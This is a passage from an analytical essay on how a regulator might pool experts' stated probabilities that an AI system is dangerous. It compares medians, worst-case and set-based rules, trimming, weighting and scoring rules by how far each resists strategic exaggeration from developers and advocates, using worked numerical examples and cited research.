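Log-odds are unbounded, so a log-odds pool needs artificial limits on the reports, and the choice of limits can change the decision. Suppose two of the five reporters always state the highest permitted probability and three always state the lowest. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the pooled probability is about 20% and the system stays restricted. With limits of 0.00001% and 99.99999%, it is about 4% and the rule releases the system. With limits of 1% and 99%, even one reporter at the top and four at the bottom give 6%, which is enough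 for restriction. The limits, which the decision-maker might think of as a technical detail, therefore determine whether it takes one, two or three of the five reporters to restrict a system.

### Why nobody can pull the median towards their own view

Under the median, the advocate who believes 20% gains nothing by stating 100%, because their report is already above the middle and raising it leaves the median at 4%. The median also stays at 4% if both advocates state 100%, or if the developer who believes 1% states zero. Either the 20% advocate or the developer could change the median only by reporting a number on the other side of it, which would move it away from what they believe. If the developer stated 15%, for example, the median would rise to 10%. The assessor has no reason to exaggerate, because the median is already the number they wanted.

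This works for anybody with a single-peaked preference, meaning that they have an ideal pooled number and like the result no better as it moves further from that ideal in either direction. A rule is strategy-proof if no reporter can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out every strategy-proof rule for people with single-peaked preferences on a line. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) explains that the rules that treat everybody equally all take the median of the reports and some fixed numbers, known as phantom voters. If the rule must also adopt any number on which everybody agrees, a panel of five needs four phantoms between 0% and 100%.

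The decision-maker can choose the phantoms to suit the purpose. Two at 0% and two at 100% give the ordinary median. All four at 100% give the highest report, and all four at 0% give the lowest. All four at 3% make 3% a default that the panel can change only if all five reports are on the same side of it. If all five were above 3%, the rule would use the lowest.

Phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give the same formula that Chambers and colleagues found for the outcome of lying under a linear pool, so a decision-maker could reach the same 20% in the running example without anyone needing to lie. This would be an improvement because the decision-maker would also learn that the others believed 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%, instead of seeing four zeros.

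The ordinary median has a drawback even when everybody is honest. It would still be 4% if the two advocates believed 90% and 99% instead of 10% and 20%. If they had good reasons for their alarm, the decision-maker would be ignoring the most important information in the reports. The median's insensitivity to extreme reports makes exaggeration useless, but it also makes a sincere warning useless unless most of the panel shares it.

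### Dangers that come in degrees

The amount of harm a system does can also vary, and different decisions may depend on different amounts. Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's result to this case. Each expert gives a probability for every level on an ordered scale, such as the strength of an earthquake. For each level, the rule combines the experts' probabilities that the outcome will not exceed it. They call a rule level-strategyproof if no expert can bring the pooled probability at any level closer to what they believe by misreporting. They prove that such rules apply one of Moulin's formulas at each level, with phantoms that can rise but never fall as the level rises.

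Suppose the five reporters again put the probability of more than a billion dollars of damage at 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 20%, and the probability of more than 100 million dollars at 3%, 5%, 8%, 30% and 40%. The medians are 4% and 8%. A regulator could ask these questions before deciding how much damage should count as dangerous. If the reporters wanted the medians to match their own beliefs, none of them would gain by exaggerating either answer.

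No set of phantoms does everything well. If two of three experts are certain of slight harm and one is certain of severe harm, the ordinary median makes slight harm certain. Phantoms spaced evenly between 0% and 100% instead give a pooled probability of two thirds for slight harm and one third for severe harm, so every expert has some influence. But evenly spaced phantoms can also give zero probability to an outcome that every expert thinks possible. Suppose one of two experts puts slight, moderate and severe harm at 10%, 10% and 80%, and the other puts them at 80%, 10% and 10%. With two experts there is one evenly spaced phantom, at 50%, and the pooled probability of moderate harm is zero.

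The scale also needs a natural order. If three experts each rule out a different one of three outcomes and think the other two equally likely, the median for each outcome is 50%, and the probabilities add up to 150%. Scaling them down to add up to 100% lets experts gain from lying again. Laraki and Varloot point out that if the pooled probability of every possible event may depend only on the probabilities experts give to that event, the rule has to be a weighted average. A weighted average is open to manipulation unless one expert has all the weight.

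### Averages and medians in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann compared the two rules in an experiment with 120 people. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects, and each person earned more the closer the result was to an ideal division that the experimenters had assigned to them. Half the groups used the average of the five proposals, and the other half used the median for each project, with the medians scaled to add up to 100.

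When proposals were averaged, people exaggerated, as the theory predicts, at least when the best strategy was easy to see. None of the 288 results under the average matched what honest proposals would have produced. Under the median, 39 of 288 (13.5%) did. The share was 24% when people knew each other's ideals and 7% when they did not. An exact match is a demanding test, because one false proposal can be enough to prevent it, but this is still far less honesty than one might expect under a rule that mostly rewards it.

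Many of the false proposals under the median did no harm to the people who made them. Someone whose ideal is above the median gets the same result from any proposal above it, so honesty is a best choice but not the only one. A regulator could therefore get a sound median from unreliable individual reports. Even though the rule gave advocates no reason to lie, their numbers may not be their real beliefs.

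The median also produced somewhat better results. A division is efficient if no other division would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Under the median, 77% of the divisions were efficient, compared with 70% under the average, though this difference was statistically clear only when people knew each other's ideals. The median reached the division with the highest total payoff in 13% of cases, and the average never did.

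With three projects, the scaled median is not fully strategy-proof. In one set of ideals, honest proposals would have given the first person 12.5, 12.5 and 75 units instead of their ideal 20, 20 and 60. That person could have got exactly their ideal by proposing 35, 35 and 30. None of the subjects managed to exploit such an opportunity. Professional advisers with time and a spreadsheet probably would, so the experiment may make complicated rules look harder to manipulate than they are.

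Puppe and Rollmann say that their results for the average agree with earlier experiments on simpler choices, including Marchese and Montefiori's *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011). Under the median, honesty is always a best choice, but Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median also has many other equilibria, some of them inefficient. For example, if all five reporters stated 50%, no single person could change the median, whereas the average would move a little if one of them corrected their number.

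The experimenters also assigned people an ideal result and paid them according to how close the actual result came to it. This matches the single-peaked preferences in the theory, but a developer whose revenue depends on the verdict may not have such preferences about beliefs.

### What the median leaves open

Taking the median removes one reason to exaggerate a prior, which is to offset other people's reports. If everybody wants restriction exactly when they believe the danger is at least 5%, nobody can get a verdict they prefer by lying.

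Taking the median does not prevent exaggeration when a reporter's weighting of the two errors differs from the rule's. Suppose the developer whose prior is 8% and whose private threshold is 50% replaces the reporter whose prior is 2%. The honest reports are then 1%, 4%, 8%, 10% and 20%, and the median of 8% leads to restriction. If the developer reports 1% instead, the median falls to 4% and the system is released, which is the verdict the developer wanted and could also get by reporting alone.

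This is consistent with Moulin's theorem. A developer who only wants release has a single-peaked preference over the pooled number, since anything below 5% is equally good and anything higher is equally bad. The theorem guarantees that the developer can do no better than to state a number they would like the rule to use, but that number need not be what they believe. A decision-maker needs the belief to apply Bayes' rule.

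When the people on a panel have a stake in the verdict, taking the median amounts to a majority vote. If at least three of five people state 5% or more, the system stays restricted, and otherwise it is released. A developer who states 4% has the same effect as one who states one in a million, so the numbers carry no more information than a show of hands. The median is still much safer than a linear pool, under which one determined person could restrict the system against everyone else's wishes. But if most of the panel had the same financial interest, they would get the verdict that served it every time.

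If a test is still to come, the reports are slightly more informative but no more honest. The developer who believes 8% would then want the rule to use the prior of about 0.46% calculated in the second section. Under the median, the developer has no reason to report less than that, but no reason to report 8% either.

### When beliefs and costs are both private

Perhaps a rule that asked people about their costs as well as their beliefs could get honest answers about both. Bahel and Sprumont (2020) examined this possibility in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* for groups that must choose a plan under uncertainty, where a plan specifies what will happen in each possible state of the world. They required the rule to be strategy-proof and to choose a plan whenever everybody thinks it is the best one.

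Their example is a city council deciding where to build an airport. It cannot find a satisfactory way to get honest answers about the sites, so it makes the choice depend on a horse race. Ann might choose the site if the first horse wins and Bob if the second does. Or Ann could choose in whichever case she thinks more likely, and Bob in the other. They might also start with one case each and swap if both prefer to. All of these rules are strategy-proof, and Bahel and Sprumont prove that every rule meeting their two requirements is a combination of such arrangements. The result in any one state of the world depends on the preferences of at most two people, however large the group is. If the rule must also never choose a plan when everybody would prefer another before the outcome is known, one person has to make every decision.

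This discouraging result does not fully apply to AI, because Bahel and Sprumont assume that the group can combine any choice in one state with any choice in another. Under that assumption, a regulator could choose the plan "restrict the system if it is dangerous and release it if it is safe", which nearly everybody would support. But nobody knows which state is the true one, so the regulator must make the same choice in both. Bahel and Sprumont exclude insurance for a similar reason, since a couple has to buy it before knowing whether their house will burn down.

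When the only options are restriction and release, a simple majority vote is strategy-proof and gives everyone an equal say. It avoids near-dictatorship by collecting much less information, since each vote combines a person's belief and possible losses into one answer without revealing either. If there were several options, from light conditions to a complete ban, and everyone wanted the outcome as close as possible to their own preferred strictness, the median of their preferred options would work too. The difficulty returns when a regulator wants a probability that it can combine with later evidence and with losses that the reporters do not share.

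### Who chooses the panel?

Lying has little effect on a median, but choosing who gets to report can have a large one. If the decision-maker adds two more advocates, who honestly believe 10% and 20%, to the original five reporters, the median rises from 4% to 10% and the verdict changes from release to restriction. Adding two more developers who believe 1% and 2% instead lowers the median from 4% to 2%. The same additions would change the linear pool from 7.4% to 9.6% or 5.7%, both above the threshold. Under a median, a developer would therefore do better to try to influence who is appointed than to exaggerate its report.

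Laraki and Varloot mention the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations 70% of the time and has faced several controversies over members' conflicts of interest. Such conflicts would be worse on an AI panel, because many of the people who know a system well work for its developer. Excluding them would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but also a good deal of knowledge. It would still leave members who hoped to work for a developer later, or who depended on donors with strong views about the danger.

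The decision-maker could at least stop a company from gaining influence by sending more people. Laraki and Varloot allow experts to have different weights, so a rule could give each organisation the same total weight however many of its staff reported. Somebody would still have to decide whether two advocacy groups with the same funder counted as separate organisations.

Choosing the panel by lot prevents anyone from controlling individual appointments, but it makes the verdict depend partly on luck. If 40% of a large pool of qualified people want restriction, a random panel of five will have a majority for restriction about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15% of the time. A larger panel reduces the role of luck, but whoever defines who is qualified for the pool can still shift the median before anyone states a prior.

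## Do worst-case and set-based rules make exaggeration worse?

Once a decision-maker has chosen a panel, they can treat every stated prior as admissible and look for an action that performs reasonably well under all of them. This avoids reducing the priors to an average or a median, which can suggest more knowledge than anybody on the panel has. Statisticians call such a set of probabilities a credal set. In the running example, it is the range from 1% to 20%. Most of the rules in this section depend only on the two ends of the range, so let $l$ be the lowest report and $u$ the highest.

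Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) give the usual motive for worst-case and set-based rules in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*. An investor is considering a business that will fail badly if the globe warms by three or four degrees, and asks experts how likely that is. The experts disagree, and past frequencies are little help because nothing quite like the present warming has happened before. If the experts can't agree on a probability, the investor has little reason to be sure that any one of their estimates is correct. A regulator asking about a new AI system is in much the same position.

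*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) examines which probabilities belong in the set. In its example, the French government puts the chance of severe warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. If a European policymaker wants to respect every preference that both governments hold under all the probabilities they consider plausible, she must stay within the overlap, 40% to 50%. If she respects such agreement only where both governments value the possible outcomes alike, she may use anything from 10% to 60%. In a panel like the one in the running example, five people each state a different number, so there is no overlap and only the full range is left. But these results are about people's beliefs, and a regulator has only their reports.

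### The worst-case rule

The best-known rule for a credal set, or set of priors, picks the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they followed this rule with some set of priors. The most distinctive condition is that a person who finds two gambles equally good never considers a mixture of them worse, since mixing hedges against not knowing the odds. The set in the theorem describes the decision-maker's own preferences, and the theorem does not require filling it with numbers from interested parties.

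With the costs from the running example, restriction has an expected cost of $1-p$, which is worst at the lowest report, and release has an expected cost of $19p$, which is worst at the highest. The rule restricts when

$$19u \geq 1 - l.$$

For the five honest priors this compares 3.8 with 0.99, so the system stays restricted. Now suppose that all five people have a prior of 2%, and one of them is an advocate whose private threshold is 0.5%. Honest reports would lead to release, but if the advocate states 5.2%, the rule restricts the system, however large the panel is.

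The developers can do almost nothing to counter a high report. A lower report makes restriction look slightly worse, but if the lowest report falls from 1% to zero, the highest report needed for restriction only rises from about 5.21% to 5.26%. If anyone reports 5.3%, the developers can't prevent restriction by lowering their own reports.

Larger panels make this worse even if nobody lies. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of honestly believing 5.3% or more. The rule then restricts 23% of the time with a panel of five, and 99% of the time with a panel of a hundred. A median would become more stable as the panel grew. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can settle a matter alone, the person with the most extreme judgement tends to settle it.

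### Why nobody needs to answer back

The advocate's lie was small, and it doesn't start the chain of further lies that Chambers and colleagues find under the linear pool, because there are no opposing exaggerations to cancel. The advocate who believes 20% gets restriction by reporting it truthfully, since it is already the highest report. The developers can't lower the highest report, so they gain nothing by lowering their own.

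Taking the highest report as the pooled number is in fact strategy-proof for people with single-peaked preferences, since it is one of Moulin's rules from the previous section. The advocate who believes 20% gets exactly that number. Everybody else would like a lower one, but the only change they can make is to raise it. The worst-case rule is very nearly the same thing. (It differs in the narrow band between 5% and 5.26%, where somebody who believes 5.1% and accepts the official costs might have to add a fraction of a point.)

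The worst-case rule and averaging give even more similar results when the decision varies smoothly. If the group in Chambers and colleagues' model applied the worst-case rule to the range from 1% to 20%, it would devote 20% of its wealth to preparing for the event, because the highest prior in the range is the worst case for any share below half. The linear pool also ended at 20%, but only after one advocate had stated 100% and everybody else zero. On a small panel facing a rare danger, averaging therefore gives the most worried person as much power as the worst-case rule does, and it also loses everybody else's information.

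### When a test is still to come

Evidence can partly offset a high reported prior. The usual way to apply a test result to a credal set is to update every prior in it. After an all-clear from the test that is right five times in six, the range of 1% to 20% becomes 0.2% to 4.8%, and the worst-case rule allows the system's release. The advocate who believes 20% would have to report about 21.7% to keep it restricted.

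No test result can lower a report of 100%, because multiplying infinite odds by any likelihood ratio leaves them infinite. If one person states 100%, the worst-case rule restricts the system after every possible test. The linear pool is less vulnerable. If one advocate states 100% and the other four people are honest, the average is 23.4%, and an all-clear with a likelihood ratio of 1/10 lowers it to 3%. A regulator using the worst-case rule would at least need to forbid reports of 100%. Even after a report of 99%, lifting the restriction would require an all-clear about 1,800 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one.

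The worst-case rule can also lead a regulator to make a plan and then abandon it. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, a comparison of rules for credal sets, mentions that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against the rule when decisions come in sequence. The running example can show the kind of trouble involved. Suppose the advocate who believes 20% states 25%. Before the test, following its result has a worst expected cost of 0.92, against 0.99 for restricting regardless and 4.75 for releasing regardless. The regulator therefore plans to release the system after an all-clear. When the all-clear arrives, the 25% falls to 6.25%. Releasing now has a worst expected cost of 1.19, and restricting has one just under 1, so under the same rule the regulator restricts the system.

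The regulator could avoid this by committing to the plan in advance. The advocate would then have to state a probability of about 27.5% for the rule to select restriction whatever the test showed. That isn't a big obstacle for someone willing to lie, but the regulator would no longer pay for a test and then ignore it.

### Minimax regret

The worst-case rule looks lopsided because a dangerous release does so much more harm than a needless restriction. A common alternative is to compare regrets. The regret of an action under a given prior is its expected loss minus that of the better action under the same prior. Restricting has an expected loss of $1-p$ and releasing has one of $19p$, and the two are equal at 5%. Below 5%, restriction is the mistake and its regret is $1-20p$. Above 5%, release is the mistake and its regret is $20p-1$.

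If the reports lie on both sides of 5%, the worst regret of restriction is therefore $1-20l$ and the worst regret of release is $20u-1$. Minimax regret picks the action with the smaller of these, so it restricts when $20u - 1 \geq 1 - 20l$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{l+u}{2} \geq 5\%.$$

The rule compares the midpoint of the range with the 5% danger threshold. This also works when all the reports are on one side of 5%, because the midpoint is then on that side too. Different costs would change the threshold, but the rule would still use the midpoint. However, if the regulator measured regret against the best action for somebody who knew whether the system was dangerous, the rule would again be the same as the worst-case rule, because the right action costs nothing in this example.

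For the five honest priors the midpoint is 10.5%, so the system stays restricted. A single report of 10% always forces restriction, because the lowest report can't be less than zero. But if the highest report is between 5% and 10%, a developer can get the system released by reporting a low enough number. For example, if the highest report is 8% and the lowest is 3%, the midpoint is 5.5%, and the developer with the lowest report can get the system released by stating 1.9% instead. The advocate can reply with 8.1%, the developer with 1.8%, and so on until the advocate states 10%.

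The midpoint of the lowest and highest reports also isn't strategy-proof, unlike the highest report. Klaus and Protopapas (2020) use it as an example in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, which extends Moulin's results to rules that choose an interval. With only two reporters, the midpoint is their average, so it has all the problems of averages. The full range from lowest to highest is strategy-proof under their definitions, provided that people compare two ranges by the best and worst points in each. A developer who cares only about the verdict wouldn't judge a range that way.

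### Unanimity for restriction

A regulator who worries more about needless restrictions might reverse the worst-case rule and restrict only when every report is at least 5%. The lowest report then decides, so the five honest priors lead to release, as they would even if four of the five people were certain of disaster.

If all five believed 8%, a developer with a private threshold of 50% could get the system released by stating 4.9%, and the other four couldn't prevent it even by stating 100%. This rule lets the least worried person decide. Because it amounts to taking the lowest report, it is also strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences, and it gives nobody a reason to answer an exaggeration with another one.

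When people hold ranges of priors, they can unanimously support a policy for different reasons. Two people who both accept any prior from 1% to 20% might support the same licensing scheme, one because it makes sense at 1% and the other because it makes sense at 20%. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, call this spurious unanimity. They identify it as the source of a result in which respecting such agreement usually means letting one person's tastes prevail.

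Letting people state ranges also gives them a new way to cheat, by pretending to be certain. Suppose the regulator uses only the overlap of the reported ranges. If four people state 1% to 10% and a developer states exactly 2%, the overlap is 2% and the system is released. Danan and colleagues prove that under their overlap principle, a person with one precise prior either has no influence or imposes that prior on everybody. Paying people to state honest ranges is also harder than paying them to state honest numbers. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) find in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no fixed payment formula rewards only the honest range, although a randomised one can.

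### Rules that leave both actions open

Some set-based rules exclude only clearly inferior actions. Under maximality, the regulator drops an action if another action is better under every admissible prior. Under E-admissibility, the regulator keeps only actions that are best under at least one admissible prior. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that E-admissibility is stricter, so any action that passes it also passes maximality.

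Troffaes compares the rules on a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. One of the six available bets pays 2.35 whichever side comes up, and the worst-case rule picks this safe bet. Maximality keeps it along with three others. E-admissibility keeps only those three, because for every probability in the range one of them has a higher expected payoff than the safe bet. The worst-case rule can therefore choose a bet that nobody with a definite prior in that range would choose.

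The same thing can happen to an AI system if there is a third option. Suppose a monitored release has a loss of 0.97 whether or not the system is dangerous. It is never the best choice under a single prior, because either restriction or release always has an expected loss of 0.95 or less. But with reports from 1% to 20%, restriction has a worst expected loss of 0.99, so the worst-case rule picks the monitored release. This gives the developers some influence after all. If the lowest report were 4%, restriction would have a worst expected loss of 0.96 and the system would stay restricted. A developer who believed 4% could therefore get the monitored release by reporting 2.9%.

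When the only options are restriction and release, maximality and E-admissibility give the same result. If every report is below 5%, both rules exclude restriction. If every report is at or above 5%, they exclude release (or release is no better than restriction, for a report of exactly 5%). If the reports fall on both sides of 5%, as the five honest priors do, the rules permit either action and give no further guidance.

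Exaggerating a report can widen a credal set, but under these rules it cannot exclude an action that honest reports would have left open, unless the liar's true position was one of the extremes. Usually the most a liar can achieve is a deadlock. Someone then has to decide what happens, and that decision matters more than the mathematics of the rules.

### The default decides

One report is enough to preserve the default, but overturning it requires every report to favour the other side. If the system stays restricted until the rule excludes restriction, a single report of 5% or more keeps it restricted. If the developer may release the system until the rule excludes release, a single report below 5% allows release.

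A test doesn't remove this advantage. After an all-clear, all five honest reports favour release, but if restriction is the default, the advocate who believes 20% can block release by reporting 21%. After a warning, even if everyone reports honestly, the developer whose prior is 1% updates only to 4.8%. If release is the default, that one report is enough to release a system that has just failed its test.

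Current AI rules mostly make release the default, since the California and New York laws don't require developers to wait for anyone's approval. But a company that takes precautions whenever it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability makes precaution the default for that capability. One worried expert is then enough to trigger the precautions, if the company counts that expert's report.

A regulator could respond to a deadlock by ordering more tests, but this isn't entirely neutral, because whoever benefits from the default can prolong the testing by reporting a more extreme prior. To bring the honest range of 1% to 20% entirely below 5%, an all-clear has to be about 4.75 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one. In Kaur's calculation from the first section, which compares a model that misbehaves once in a hundred prompts with one that misbehaves half as often, that takes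 about 310 clean prompts. If the advocate states 99% instead of 20%, it takes about 1,500. A developer can cause a similar delay by understating the risk. A warning with a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 is enough to raise a prior of 1% to the threshold, but a stated prior of 0.01% requires a ratio of about 526. A company that is already selling its system would benefit from that delay.

### How the rules compare

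The five honest priors lead to different verdicts under different rules, so they make a poor starting point for comparing how easily people can overturn a verdict. The table below instead uses two cases in which all five people hold the same prior. At 2% every rule leads to release, and at 8% every rule leads to restriction. The last column shows whether the people who didn't lie can restore the original verdict by changing their own reports.

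| Rule | To force restriction when all believe 2% | To force release when all believe 8% | Can the others offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | one states 17% | two state less than 0.5% | Release: yes. Restriction: only until the liar states 25% |
| Log-odds pool | one states 70% | one states 0.7% | Yes, unless somebody states 0% or 100% |
| Trimmed mean | two state 11% | three state less than 3.5% | Release: yes. Restriction: only until both liars state 15% |
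| Median | three state 5% | three state less than 5% | No |
| Worst-case rule | one states 5.2% | all five state less than 5% | Restriction: not once the liar states 5.3% |
| Minimax regret | one states 8% | one states less than 2% | Release: yes, with one report of 10%. Restriction: not once the liar states 10% |
| Unanimity for restriction, or dominance with release as default | all five state 5% | one states less than 5% | No |
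| Dominance with restriction as default | one states 5% | all five state less than 5% | No |

Worst-case and set-based rules make exaggeration worse in that one person can settle the verdict and nobody can stop them. A linear pool gives a single person that power only on a small panel. If a hundred people believed 2%, it would take four reports of 100% to push the average above 5% and about fifty false reports to push the median above it. Under the worst-case rule, one report of 5.2% would be enough.

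But the lie is much smaller. A person who believes 2% multiplies the odds by less than three to state 5.2%, and by about ten to state 17%. They also don't have to guess what anybody else will say, and the rest of the panel has no reason to respond. A regulator who kept the individual reports would probably find more truth in them than in a set of reports of 0% and 100%. But a false 5.2% is harder to spot because it looks reasonable, whereas averaging, at equilibrium, produces numbers that nobody could take for honest beliefs.

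If everyone on the panel accepts the official costs, the worst-case rule gives them little reason to lie, and the remaining objection is that the most worried person is often wrong. But if even one member would restrict the system at 0.5%, that member's private threshold effectively replaces the official one.

### Dropping the extreme reports

The obvious repair is to discard the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports before forming the set. A lone liar then has no effect, and the worst-case rule restricts only if at least $k+1$ reports are high. Some theory supports this trimming. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) proves that if at most $k$ experts are dishonest, averaging the reports left after trimming protects best against the worst case when the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth. The harm depends on the share of experts who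 are dishonest, not on their number.

Their proof covers experts who can only answer "high" or "low", and who share a prior and have equally accurate evidence. It also requires the proportion of dishonest experts to be small enough. People who disagree about the danger of AI don't share a prior, so an extreme report from one of them is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than an odd score from a judge. When Guo and Kong allow more varied evidence and reports, they find that a small group of dishonest experts can do serious damage.

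Someone also has to choose $k$, and a regulator who did so after seeing the reports could choose the verdict. In the running example, dropping one report from each end ($k=1$) leaves a range of 2% to 10%, and the worst-case rule still leads to restriction. Dropping two from each end ($k=2$) leaves only the median of the five reports, the assessor's 4%, and the rule leads to release.

Trimming can also make it easier for people to do each other favours. Klaus and Protopapas give an example with three people whose ideal points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The rule takes the range from the lowest report to the second lowest, so the highest has no effect. If the middle person reports 0.6 instead of 0.5, the range grows from 0–0.5 to 0–0.6. The middle person is no worse off, because the range still contains 0.5 and its worst point for them is still 0, while the person who wanted 1 is better off. An advocate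 whose report the rule would discard might therefore look for a friendly colleague nearer the middle.

Trimming does harm when the discarded person was right. Suppose four people believe 2%, and the fifth honestly believes 20% because of something the others haven't seen. With $k=1$, the system is released. If 20% is correct, release has an expected cost of 3.8 and restriction would have cost 0.8, so trimming raises the expected cost by 3. If the fifth person was lying and 2% is correct, trimming lowers it by 0.6, from 0.98 to 0.38. Trimming is therefore worth it only if the chance that the fifth person is right is less than one in six. In most fields, a lone dissenter seems unlikely to have a one-in-six chance of being right, but a former employee who has seen the internal test results may have one.

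### Asking for evidence before a prior counts

A regulator could instead admit a prior to the set only if its author can support it with evidence that others can check. Nobody seems to have worked out a theory of this condition for credal sets. It would probably exclude a developer's prior of one in a million and an advocate's prior of 99%, since neither person is likely to have evidence that strong.

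A standard for justifying priors would do much less to prevent the lies that a worst-case rule invites. An advocate who believes the probability is 2% only has to justify 5.2%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups of thoughtful people differed by a factor of about 200 in their odds. Almost any respectable argument about AI would support a factor of three. If the regulator set the standard high enough to exclude 5.2%, it would probably exclude 2% as well, and if no priors were left in the set, the default would apply.

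A regulator can also count evidence of this kind twice. Suppose an advocate's prior is 4% and a safety test gives a warning with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability to 17%. If the advocate submits 17% as a prior, citing the warning in support, and the regulator then applies the same warning to it, the result is 51%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require that the supporting evidence be separate from the test results it is about to count. Developers could make the same mistake with clean results, and might find it easier to overlook.

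An extreme report that is honest and right counts only if the reporter can show why. Much of the best evidence about a system belongs to its developer, so an outsider may have a sound suspicion but no way to document it, and an employee may have seen the documents but have no right to share them. The condition then causes the same loss of 3 as trimming did, and the loss falls most heavily on warnings about dangers that have no precedent. The condition can also exclude honest reassurance. When the American armed forces disagreed about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, no service had much evidence, so a strict condition would have thrown out the lower estimates along with the exaggerated ones. Letting people submit evidence in confidence would help the employee, but not the outsider.

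### Weighting priors by confidence

The full range ignores how many people hold each view. As Crès and colleagues point out, if nine experts say 40% and one says 10%, the range is the same as if nine had said 10% and one 40%. They suggest that the decision-maker consider a limited set of weightings of the experts instead of every possible one. Each weighting gives a weighted average of the priors, and the credal set is the set of these averages. The weights can express how much the decision-maker trusts each expert. Hill (2012) proves in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* that, among rules that judge an action only by the experts' own worst-case valuations of it, this is the only kind that always respects unanimous preferences.

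One simple version caps the weight that any one person can have. With a cap of 40%, the five honest priors give a range from 2%, when the two developers have as much weight as possible, to 12.8%, when the two advocates do. The regulator still restricts under the worst-case rule. When everybody believes 2%, the cap means that a lone liar has to state 9.9% instead of 5.2% to force restriction. If the cap falls to 20%, all five people must have equal weight, and the set shrinks to a single average, which is the linear pool.

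On a small panel, capping each member's weight doesn't stop one report from deciding the outcome. If the cap is 5.3% or more, a member who states 100% still forces restriction even when everyone else states zero, and a cap low enough to prevent this only works on a panel of more than 20 people. The weights could instead reflect how much each member is trusted, but members would then compete to seem trustworthy. If the regulator relied on how confident they said they were, they could exaggerate their confidence too. Past accuracy would be a better guide, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament it did not separate the specialists from the superforecasters.

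Weighting works better than trimming when an extreme reporter is right, because that person's report can still lead to a restriction. If four people believe 2% and one believes 20%, the worst-case rule restricts the system as long as it allows the fifth person a weight of at least 17.5%. If the fifth person believes only 10%, the necessary weight rises to about 40%. But because the size of a report matters again, people can gain by exaggerating. With a weight of at most 10%, the person who believes 20% would have to report about 34% to get the system restricted, and the other four would then have a reason to lower their own reports.

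## Can payment for accuracy outweigh a stake in the decision?

Under all the rules so far, a reporter who turns out to be wrong loses nothing. A decision-maker could change that by paying reporters according to how well their stated priors match what happens, so that exaggerating costs them money. The decision-maker must then eventually learn whether each system was dangerous, including the systems it restricted. It may never learn this when the danger is a catastrophe, but suppose for now that it always does.

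### How a payment can reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if nothing a person could report earns more on average than stating their real belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less on average.

The quadratic score, or Brier score, takes its name from Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950. Someone who states a probability $r$ pays a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if the danger occurs and $r^2$ if it doesn't, multiplied by a scale $b$ that the decision-maker chooses. With a scale of 1, a reporter who believes $p$ expects to pay

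$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (p-r)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r = p$. At a scale of $100, the assessor who believes the probability is 4% expects a penalty of $3.84 for stating 4%, $4.00 for stating zero and $6.40 for stating 20%. The honest report has the lowest expected penalty, but it is only 16 cents lower than the penalty for stating zero.

The logarithmic score pays $b$ times the logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what actually happened. Under this score, a lie costs on average

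$$b\left[p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\right],$$

which is also zero only when $r = p$. Someone who states a probability of zero loses an unlimited amount if the danger occurs.

For rare dangers, the logarithmic score penalizes developers and advocates more evenly than the quadratic score does. In the first section, a developer who believed 2% reported 0.2%, and an advocate who believed 10% reported about 53%, each changing the odds tenfold. The advocate's lie reduces expected payment about 560 times as much as the developer's under the quadratic score, but about 15 times as much under the logarithmic score.

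### A billion-dollar reason to lie

Suppose a developer believes the probability that its system is dangerous is 8%, and gains $1 billion if the regulator approves the system, whatever happens afterwards. The regulator will approve the system if the reported probability is below 5%. Only the developer reports a probability, and no test will follow, so it can get approval by stating 4.9%.

Under the quadratic score, this lie costs the developer $b \times (0.08 - 0.049)^2$ on average, or about a thousandth of the scale $b$. The scale has to be about $1 trillion to cancel a gain of $1 billion. Under the logarithmic score, the lie costs about 0.87% of the scale, so the scale has to be about $115 billion.

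The regulator could also concentrate the whole payment at the threshold. A developer that states less than 5% would have to accept a bet of size $B$, receiving $0.05B$ if the system is safe and paying $0.95B$ if it is dangerous. A developer that believes the probability of danger is exactly 5% expects to break even. One that believes it is 8% expects to lose $0.03B$, so a bet of about $33 billion would deter it from stating less than 5%.

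| Payment | Size needed | Cost of lying if the danger occurs | Saving from lying if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | $1.04 trillion | $60 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Logarithmic score | $115 billion | $56 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Bet at 5% | $33 billion | $32 billion | $1.7 billion |

The sizes differ so much partly because the formulas use different units. It is fairer to compare how much the lie would cost if the danger occurred. That cost is nearly the same for the two scores and a little over half as much for the bet. The bet is cheaper, but it only reveals whether the developer's belief is below 5%. A developer that believes the probability is 8% has no reason to report 8% rather than 60%, so a regulator could not combine the answer with a later test.

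Even $32 billion may be more than a developer can pay. A developer that could lose at most $10 billion could bet at most about $10.5 billion, and it would still gain by lying whenever its belief was between 5% and about 14.5%.

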